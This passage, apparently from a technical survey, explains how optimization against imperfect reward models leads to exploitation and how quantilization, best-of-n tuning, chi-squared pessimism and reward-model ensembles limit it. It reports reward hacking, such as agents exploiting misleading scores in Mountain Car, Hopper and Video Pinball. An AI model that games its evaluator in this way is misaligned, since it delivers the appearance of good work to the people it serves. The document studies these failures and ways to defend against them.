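They also propose limiting the agent's capabilities. They study an agent that maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. A larger λ means more optimization pressure. They prove that, as long as there is some chance that these uninformed policies differ in true value, for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy reward within the budget and a positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. They call this "Goldilocks'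 Law".

This is because the first small increase in λ changes expected true reward in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. Even a slightly informative proxy can make this covariance positive. The theorem does not show how large the improvement is, how to find the right λ, or whether a proxy the designer already has would work. The paper's abstract refers to "valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement over a useless baseline.

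### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct way to limit optimization pressure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the method, which Taylor calls quantilization. The planner starts with a base distribution over plans, such as how likely a person would be to carry out each one. It ranks the plans by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up, say, 10% of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution.

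Let f be the fraction kept (the literature calls it q). If T is the set of top plans with total base probability f, the planner's output is

q(x) = p(x)/f for plans in T, and 0 for all others

(If the cutoff falls on a single plan, the planner includes only part of that plan's probability.) No plan becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. Now let c(x) be the harm a plan does that its score leaves out, and suppose this is never negative. Then

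E_q[c] = Σ q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/f) · c(x) = E_p[c]/f

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of plans causes, on average, at most 10 times as much hidden harm as sampling from the base distribution would. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. The bound holds even if neither the planner nor its developers know which plans are harmful.

The same reasoning gives q(E) ≤ p(E)/f for the probability of choosing an exploit. If the base distribution produces exploits once in a million draws, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% (f = 0.01) will choose one at most once in 10,000 draws. The limit is exact when exploits have the highest scores, because they are then all in the top 1%. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/f), or about 4.6 nats here.

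Limiting how likely each plan can become also answers the old objection that an agent that settles for "good enough" might build a maximizer as an easy way to reach its target. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing decisions over to a maximizer.

The price is a lower score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true value as the score plus a hidden component, which makes it possible to calculate the trade-off. In the following example, scores under the base distribution are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden harm is 0.01:

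| Fraction kept | Average score | Maximum average hidden harm | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

As the fraction shrinks, the score rises slowly, but the possible harm grows in inverse proportion to the fraction. The guarantee is best at around 2.5%. Full maximization has no useful guarantee, since the last column falls without limit as the fraction approaches zero. These are worst cases, so a planner that keeps only 0.1% might still do well if the harmful plans have low scores.

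Taylor also proved that no other method does better against this kind of risk. If a planner makes some plan t times as likely as before, that plan could carry all of the hidden harm, which would make the expected harm t times as large. The planner therefore has to limit t to limit the harm. Within that limit, it gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring plans the maximum allowed probability until no probability is left to assign, which is what a quantilizer does.

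This is why it isn't enough to subtract a penalty for unusual plans and then maximize. *When to use quantilization* points out that such a planner still chooses a single plan. If that plan had a base probability of one in a billion, it is now a billion times as likely, and so is any harm it causes. In a continuous space, where each exact plan has probability zero, the possible harm has no limit.

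### What the guarantee requires

The approach depends on a base distribution that rarely produces harmful plans and whose top fraction contains plans worth having. A uniform distribution over strings of text would not provide useful plans, because nearly all of its top 1% would still be gibberish. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion, but it is difficult to measure how often people do things that cause serious hidden harm. If that rate is unknown, a bound of 100 times the rate offers little reassurance.

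Hidden effects must also be mainly harmful. Suppose that some of the plans people choose do great good that the score misses, while others do great harm. The two might cancel out in the base distribution, so that its average hidden effect is close to zero. A quantilizer could then discard the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cases where the hidden benefit has a known upper limit, and proves that quantilizing loses its advantage without one:

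- If the hidden benefit has no upper limit but the harm does, the best guarantee comes from either full maximization or pure imitation of the base distribution.
- If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

*When to use quantilization* suggests that the last case is the most realistic one for a fully autonomous AI, whose actions could have complex long-term effects of any size, good or bad. That would restrict quantilizers to tasks narrow enough for people to capture everything important in either the score or their demonstrations.

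Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If a planner chooses from the top 10% of actions 20 times in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10^20 times as likely. If each action is harmless alone but the combination is disastrous, the factor of 10 for a single decision offers almost no protection. A planner can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but it then needs a way to sample and score them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops another approach for repeated decisions, which assumes a form of independence between costs. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the resulting policy, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

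Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the designer wants a car to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the designer wants a high game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can collect points indefinitely. For each task, Carey trained neural networks to imitate recorded human play. The quantilizers learned only from the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

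Reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher true performance. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than simple imitation of all the recordings in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. They clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper, and only when using the top 1% of recordings. Video Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. This mismatch between theory and results may be partly because the networks only approximated the distributions in the theorems. The results are good evidence against fully maximizing these scores, but much weaker evidence for quantilizing, since imitation, which ignores the score, did better in two of the three tasks.

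## Best-of-n sampling in theory

Best-of-n draws n plans from the base distribution p and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the scores have no effect, and the method is the same as sampling from the base model. As n grows without limit, it approaches maximizing over all plans and eventually finds the highest-scoring plan that p can produce.

### How n limits exploitation

The planner can return a plan only if it draws it. The chance of drawing a plan with base probability p at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np. The same holds for the set of exploits E:

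q(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − p(E))^n ≤ n · p(E)

This is the same guarantee a quantilizer gives, with n in place of 1/f. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% both make any plan at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so they share the same limit on average hidden harm. The quantilizer's choices score slightly higher, averaging the 99.5th percentile of base scores, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100.

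np is only a ceiling, and an exploit reaches it only if few plans score higher. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability when no two plans have the same score:

q(x) = F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n

F(x) is the probability that a draw from p scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The planner returns x only if it draws x at least once and draws nothing that scores higher. An exploit with a base probability of one in 10,000 and a score at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely under best-of-100. Under best-of-1,000, it is 24 times less likely than in the base model, because some other plan nearly always scores higher. At large n, the exploits that matter are those at the very top of the score range.

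### Distance from the base distribution

The formula for how far best-of-n moves from p follows from the winner's percentile. Let u be a plan's score percentile, from 0 to 1. All n draws fall below u with probability u^n, so the winner's percentile has density n · u^(n−1), while a single draw has density 1. Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = ∫ n · u^(n−1) · ln(n · u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

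The table compares this with the chance of returning an exploit that has the highest score of all and a base probability of one in 10,000.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.8% |

Distance from the base model grows only with the logarithm of n, so moving 20 nats away would take more than a billion draws. The compute needed to apply strong selection pressure this way provides some protection against exploiting the evaluator, but the last column shows that 10 nats can be more than enough to exploit it.

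Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound, and that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the base model's probability of its most likely plan. If no plan has a base probability above one in a trillion, the error at n = 60,000 is less than 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore usually close enough for long answers, but it fails when the base model keeps producing the same plan. If the model produces one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. In tests with a real language model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula already too high at n = 20 for questions like "What is the capital of France?"

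### Regret and the best n

A limit on how often the planner returns exploits doesn't show how good its choices are. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this through regret, the amount by which the planner's expected true value falls short of that of some good policy g. Their bound depends on two quantities. One is the evaluator's mean squared error over the base distribution:

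ε² = Σ p(x) · (s(x) − v(x))²

The other is the coverage coefficient, which measures how hard it is to find g's plans by sampling from p:

C = Σ g(x) · g(x)/p(x)

If C = 5, the plans that g returns are on average five times as likely under g as under p. With scores and true values on a scale from 0 to 1, and n at least a constant times C · ln(1/ε), they prove that

regret ≲ C · ln(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

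where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The search term, C · ln(1/ε)/n, falls as n grows because the planner becomes more likely to draw a plan as good as one of g's. The error term, √(n · ε²), rises because the planner increasingly selects plans on which the evaluator may be wrong.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on returned plans is at most ε times the square root of Σ q(x) · q(x)/p(x). Since q(x)/p(x) never exceeds n and the probabilities q(x) sum to 1, this sum is at most n, so the average size of the error is at most ε√n.

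To find the best n, write A for C · ln(1/ε) and minimize A/n + ε√n. The derivative is zero when A/n² = ε/(2√n), so

n = (2A/ε)^(2/3)

At this n, regret is proportional to A^(1/3) · ε^(2/3). For example, take C = 5 and ε = 0.01, and leave out the constants and the logarithm so that A = 5. The best n is then 1,000^(2/3) = 100:

| n | Search term | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
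| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By n = 10,000 the bound is useless, since regret can't exceed 1 on this scale.

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which are needed because a rising upper bound does not prove that performance falls. For any n above a small constant and any ε up to 1/4, they construct a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n has regret of about √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors, as long as that quantity is not too large for the scale. For example, suppose that 99% of plans are worth 0.5 and get correct scores, while 1% are worth 0.4 but score just above 0.5. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.01, and a single random draw is worth 0.499 on average. Best-of-100 draws at least one overrated plan 63% of the time and returns it, so its average falls to about 0.437. More draws would lower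 this further, but never below 0.4. The bound grows with √n because the construction makes the overrated plans rarer and more overrated as n increases, so regret under any single evaluator need not grow this way across all n.

Their other lower bound, which concerns tuning, shows that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n has regret of about ε^(2/3) or more. The best guarantee possible for any method that draws and scores plans is about √(C · ε²), which is proportional to ε. Reducing the evaluator's error to a tenth would cut regret to a tenth at that optimal rate, but only to about a fifth with tuned best-of-n. Because the bad problem can differ for each n, the result means that no n chosen from C and ε alone always achieves the optimal rate. Tuning n on the actual problem might still do better.

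Best-of-n does much better under uniform coverage, a stricter condition that limits C∞, the largest value of g(x)/p(x), instead of the average. The search term then becomes exp(−n/C∞), which shrinks so quickly that a small n is enough, and tuned best-of-n matches the optimal rate in ε up to a logarithmic factor. Problems with right and wrong answers can easily meet this condition. If the base model is right 20% of the time, a policy that samples only from its correct answers makes each of them exactly five times as likely, so C and C∞ are both 5. With ε = 0.01, n = 23 would bring the total to about 0.06.

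When plans vary in quality, the two coefficients can differ greatly. If g returns a plan once in 1,000 tries and p returns it once in a million, the plan's ratio is 1,000. That plan adds only 1 to C but makes C∞ at least 1,000.

### Separating search from restraint

Best-of-n falls short because n controls both how widely the planner searches and how likely it is to exploit the evaluator's errors. Increasing n makes the planner more likely to find rare good plans, but also more likely to select rare plans that the evaluator overrates.

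Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each job its own parameter. It aims to maximize the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from p:

D(q‖p) = ½ · Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x) − 1)²

This divergence equals half of the planner's own coverage coefficient minus one half. The same coefficient appears in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on evaluator error, so the penalty directly targets how far the errors can mislead the planner. The best distribution under this penalty is

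q(x) = p(x) · max{0, (s(x) − λ)/β}

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Plans that score below λ get no probability. Above λ, a plan's weight rises in a straight line with its score, unlike the exponential weights of the tilted distribution.

Suppose four equally likely plans score 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. With β = 0.5, λ is about 0.13, and the planner returns them 0%, 18%, 38% and 43% of the time. With β = 0.05, λ is 0.85, and the planner returns the top plan 75% of the time and the next one 25%. When β is 0.025 or less, it always returns the top plan.

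In practice, the planner works from samples:

1. Draw n plans from p, score them and use the scores to estimate λ.
2. Go through a set of n draws and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, max{0, (s(x) − λ)/β}.
3. Return the first plan accepted.

This is rejection sampling. Since λ is never lower than the average score minus β, the target distribution can't make any plan more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. When β = 0.01, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million therefore has at most about a one in 10,000 chance, whether the planner has 1,000 draws or a billion. Extra draws improve the estimate of λ and make the planner more likely to accept a plan, but they don't make it more selective for high scores.

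With enough draws, on the order of 1/β up to a logarithm, the guarantee is

regret ≲ √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which is the optimal rate. For C = 5 and ε = 0.01, β would be about 0.0045 and the three terms would add up to 0.07, compared with 0.15 for best-of-n in the table above. (Both figures omit constants, so the comparison is only rough.)

Huang and colleagues' term for the method, "scaling-monotonic", describes its guarantee and not every actual performance curve. Performance that starts above the guaranteed bound can still fall as n grows, though not below it. Developers also have to choose β, and its ideal value depends on C and ε, which they usually don't know.

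The experiments used maths and chemistry questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question and compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 draws. For Mistral-7B, a small open language model, accuracy changed relative to the base model as follows:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
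|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With OASST, the smallest of the reward models, best-of-n did worse than the base model alone, but adding pessimism made it do better than the base model. With ARMO-RM, the largest, pessimism reduced the gain from best-of-n. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail and found that ARMO-RM scored every wrong answer below its highest-scoring right one, so pessimism had little to correct. On MMLU, most differences were within the margin of error.

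The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each setting but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as pessimism. Their theory predicts this for tasks with right and wrong answers, where C and C∞ are equal. The experiments therefore support the claim that pessimism protects against too large an n, but they don't test pessimism's predicted advantage over well-tuned best-of-n on tasks with graded quality.

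*From Curiosity to Caution* also applies pessimism to best-of-n with a single, unmodified reward model, but its method is designed to benefit when real evaluator errors are not the worst possible for a given ε.

### When tuned best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring success with the win rate instead. (Block is also an author of the pessimism paper.) The win rate is the probability that the returned plan is truly better than a random draw from p, with ties counting as half. They also measure evaluator error by comparing plans in pairs. The pairwise error ε_pw is roughly how often the evaluator and the true value rank two random plans differently.

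Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change which sample it picks. Doubling does not change the pairwise error either, but it can greatly increase the mean squared error. Pairwise error also suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons.

For coverage, Sriraman and Block use the part of g's probability that would remain out of reach if no plan could become more than M times as likely as under p:

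E_M = Σ max{0, g(x) − M · p(x)}

If g returns a plan 30% of the time and p returns it 1% of the time, then with M = 10 that plan contributes 0.2 to the sum. They prove that, with L = ln(1/ε_pw),

win-rate regret ≲ n · ε_pw · L + E_M, where M = n/L

They also prove that no method that draws and scores plans can guarantee less than about the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

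This is consistent with the earlier result, because the construction that makes best-of-n suboptimal for expected value relies on rare plans with very high true values, which hardly affect the win rate. Suppose 99.9% of plans are worth at most 0.01 and the other 0.1% are worth 1. A planner that returns the best of the ordinary plans loses at least 0.99 of true value, but it still wins 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 99.95% for a planner that returns one of the rare plans.

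When plans are either right or wrong, win rate and expected value measure the same thing up to a constant factor, and both papers conclude that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. When quality varies by degree, the right measure depends on what is at stake. Win rate makes sense for comparing chat answers, because nobody has a meaningful numerical value for them. It is a poor measure of dangerous exploits, because it counts a disastrous plan as one lost comparison, the same as a plan slightly worse than its rival. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee small regret in expected value.

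The win-rate bound still worsens as n grows, in proportion to n rather than √n as in the expected-value bound. It is also too pessimistic to be useful with ordinary evaluators. For example, an evaluator that ranks 80% of random pairs correctly has a pairwise error of about 0.2, so the bound already exceeds 1 at n = 5 if the omitted constant is 1. The theorem shows that tuned best-of-n performs nearly as well as any other method in the worst case, though that performance may still be poor.

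To remove the dependence on n, Sriraman and Block penalize E_M, computed for the planner's own distribution instead of g. They prove that the best policy under this penalty is a quantilizer with f = 1/M, which samples from p restricted to the top 1/M of scores. An approximate version draws n plans and returns one at random from the n/M with the highest scores. With 10,000 draws and M = 100, it would return one of the top 100. This version's win-rate regret is at most about E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n, so more draws no longer weaken the guarantee.

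They also show that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than this quantilizer on win rate. Each remedy is therefore optimal for the measure its designers chose. Both have a parameter to tune, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers don't need protection against a large n.

### Choosing n

Choosing n well requires knowing how true value changes near the top of the score range. Let Q(u) be the average true value of plans at score percentile u. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

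V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how much best-of-n depends on the highest scores. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by setting the derivative of V to zero:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n · ln u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is about the 99th percentile for n = 100. Increasing n moves probability from plans below that point to plans above it, so it helps as long as the plans that gain probability have higher true values on average than those that lose it. The HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of plans with known true values, converts their scores to percentiles, and solves the equation numerically. The true values might come from a more capable reward model that takes too much compute to run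 on every draw.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u). If Q rises to one peak and then falls, a developer can therefore stop at the first peak of V. Khalaf and colleagues claim more broadly that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true value, which is too strong. Suppose that the only good plans are those between the 50th and 99th percentiles and those above the 99.99th. The chance of returning a good plan rises from 49% for a single draw to 90% at n = 10, falls to 6% at n = 500 and rises again to 99% at n = 50,000.

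Softening the maximum is an alternative to reducing n. Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random with weights that favour high scores, lets developers keep a large n and tune the temperature instead. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and true value for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best temperature achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, adds one and returns the top scorer. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of a tilted distribution with the same average score. (Ordinary best-of-n also has an effective temperature, which belongs with planning as inference.)

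Gui and colleagues base an audit on their analysis. They split a set of plans with known true values in half and use one half to check whether the top-scoring plans are worse than average. If so, they use that half to choose a cap on n and test the cap on the other half. They applied the audit to 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 responses per prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation. The audit predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, so it is better suited to setting the cap than to replacing the usual tests.

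A separate experiment shows that a failure can depend heavily on the evaluator's input. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with several reward models. When the Tulu reward model scored the answers together with the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 64 with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When it scored the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256.

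None of these methods can certify an n much larger than the sample used for tuning. If two evaluators differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, the expected true values of their best-of-n choices differ by at most nδ on a scale from 0 to 1. With n = 100, a fault in the top 0.001% of scores could change the expected true value by at most 0.001. With n = 100,000, the planner would choose a plan from that region 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues, for example, simulated slightly heavy-tailed errors and found that true value was still rising at n = 512, even though their theorem shows that it must eventually fall back to the average of the base distribution. They therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of plans tested.

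## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning measured against a known true reward

The theory of best-of-n shows that true value can fall as n grows, but not how soon this happens with real reward models. Measuring this takes a huge number of judgments of true value, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write high-scoring answers instead of choosing among its answers afterwards.

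### A model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues replaced human judgment with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they call the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They could then give any answer both a proxy score and a gold reward.

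The experiments used two methods to optimize against each proxy, best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most experiments started from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. In PPO, the model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO repeats this many times and limits how much the model changes at each step.

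One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 versus 0.48). Results for single prompts vary widely, so the trends come from averages over many prompts.

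### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and let R be the average gold reward, shifted so that the original policy gets 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can also depend on the proxy.

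The α term is a gain that grows linearly with d. We would expect this from best-of-n if scores were normally distributed, because the highest of n scores grows roughly as √(2 ln n) and KL divergence roughly as ln n. Regressional shrinkage makes the line for gold reward less steep than the line for the proxy score. The β term is a further loss that grows faster than d, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. They chose both formulas for their fit to the data and did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

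Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The following table uses invented constants, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning:

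| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 0.39 |

With these constants, best-of-n would need about 24 million draws per prompt to lose its whole gain, whereas reinforcement learning would only need to train for longer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The results followed the curve they had predicted. This was a more demanding test than the one for the reinforcement learning formula, which they fitted to the low-KL part of the data and extrapolated to the rest.

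Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning stayed nearly constant. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

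### Which method exploits the proxy more?

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and far more before gold reward starts to fall. Based on KL divergence alone, best-of-n may therefore seem more efficient but much quicker to exploit its evaluator.

KL divergence from the original model is not a comparable measure of optimization for best-of-n and PPO, because the two methods change the model's answers in different ways. Best-of-n changes an answer's probability only according to its score, so two answers with the same score keep the same relative odds. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that change may have nothing to do with the score. Suppose the original model opens one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and training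 only makes it open every answer that way. This adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, more than the total KL divergence of best-of-1,000, even if the opening affects neither the proxy score nor the gold reward.

Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL divergence.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models but estimated KL differently for the two methods. They used the usual formula for best-of-n, but for PPO they averaged half the squared log-ratio of the new and old probabilities. The two measures agree only when the policy has changed little. Some of the PPO runs went past 150 on the second measure. If the ratios are for whole answers, a value of 150 corresponds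 to a true KL divergence of at most √300 ≈ 17 nats.

Most of the difference between the two methods disappears when gold reward is plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a somewhat higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. Similarly, the earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that people rated best-of-n and PPO outputs as similar in quality when their average proxy scores were equal, although PPO had moved further from the original model in KL.

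How high the proxy score gets seems to matter more than whether best-of-n or PPO raised it. The two methods are still not equally safe in practice, because PPO can raise the score without drawing thousands of answers to every prompt. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and used the lowest of the five scores. This stopped over-optimization in best-of-n up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In PPO, it reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it without an added KL penalty. PPO may have found errors that all five models shared, or it may have optimized harder.

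### Policy size and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore did not appear to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

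Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies peaked earlier. They trained story-writing models on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge model that reasoned before choosing between two stories. As rated by their gold model, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger policies did better. The earlier peaks don't directly contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, who located peaks by KL divergence, not training step.

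Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A larger penalty made training settle closer to the original model, where the gold reward was about the same as that of an unpenalized run at the same distance. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a penalty large enough to prevent over-optimization of a single reward model also significantly reduced final performance.

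Another option is to collect new labels as the policy changes. If a run covers distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model and the same constants, the formula gives

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows slowly with k and offsets only the losses in the β term. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a simulated true reward. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round but never disappeared, and for most versions of the method the gains diminished after three rounds. The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far.

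Direct preference methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they show the same rise and fall in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in three such methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence about how a method exploits its evaluator.

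### How much optimization the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all possible answers relevant. If developers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward satisfies

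gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit has two parts. First, moving K nats from a policy chosen without knowledge of the rewards can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). Second, the data limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the best possible choice is the best of those 2pM. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this second limit by only about 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

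Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit. They conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly as ln(pM), since a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimization. The theorem supports only the claim about smaller budgets. The proxy in their construction is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so for any policy the average proxy score equals the average true reward. With this proxy, true reward levels off and extra KL neither raises nor lowers it. True reward can decline only if the proxy gets those expectations wrong, as learned reward models do.

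Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each amount of data, they found the n with the highest average gold reward and fitted a curve to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on ln M, 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The square root of ln M fitted significantly better than ln M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to around 95 or 96%, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest.

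This is good evidence that the best achievable reward grows very slowly with data. It doesn't show whether true reward falls or flattens after the peak, because the fits use just the highest point of each curve. Aouad and colleagues write that performance "can plateau or degrade".

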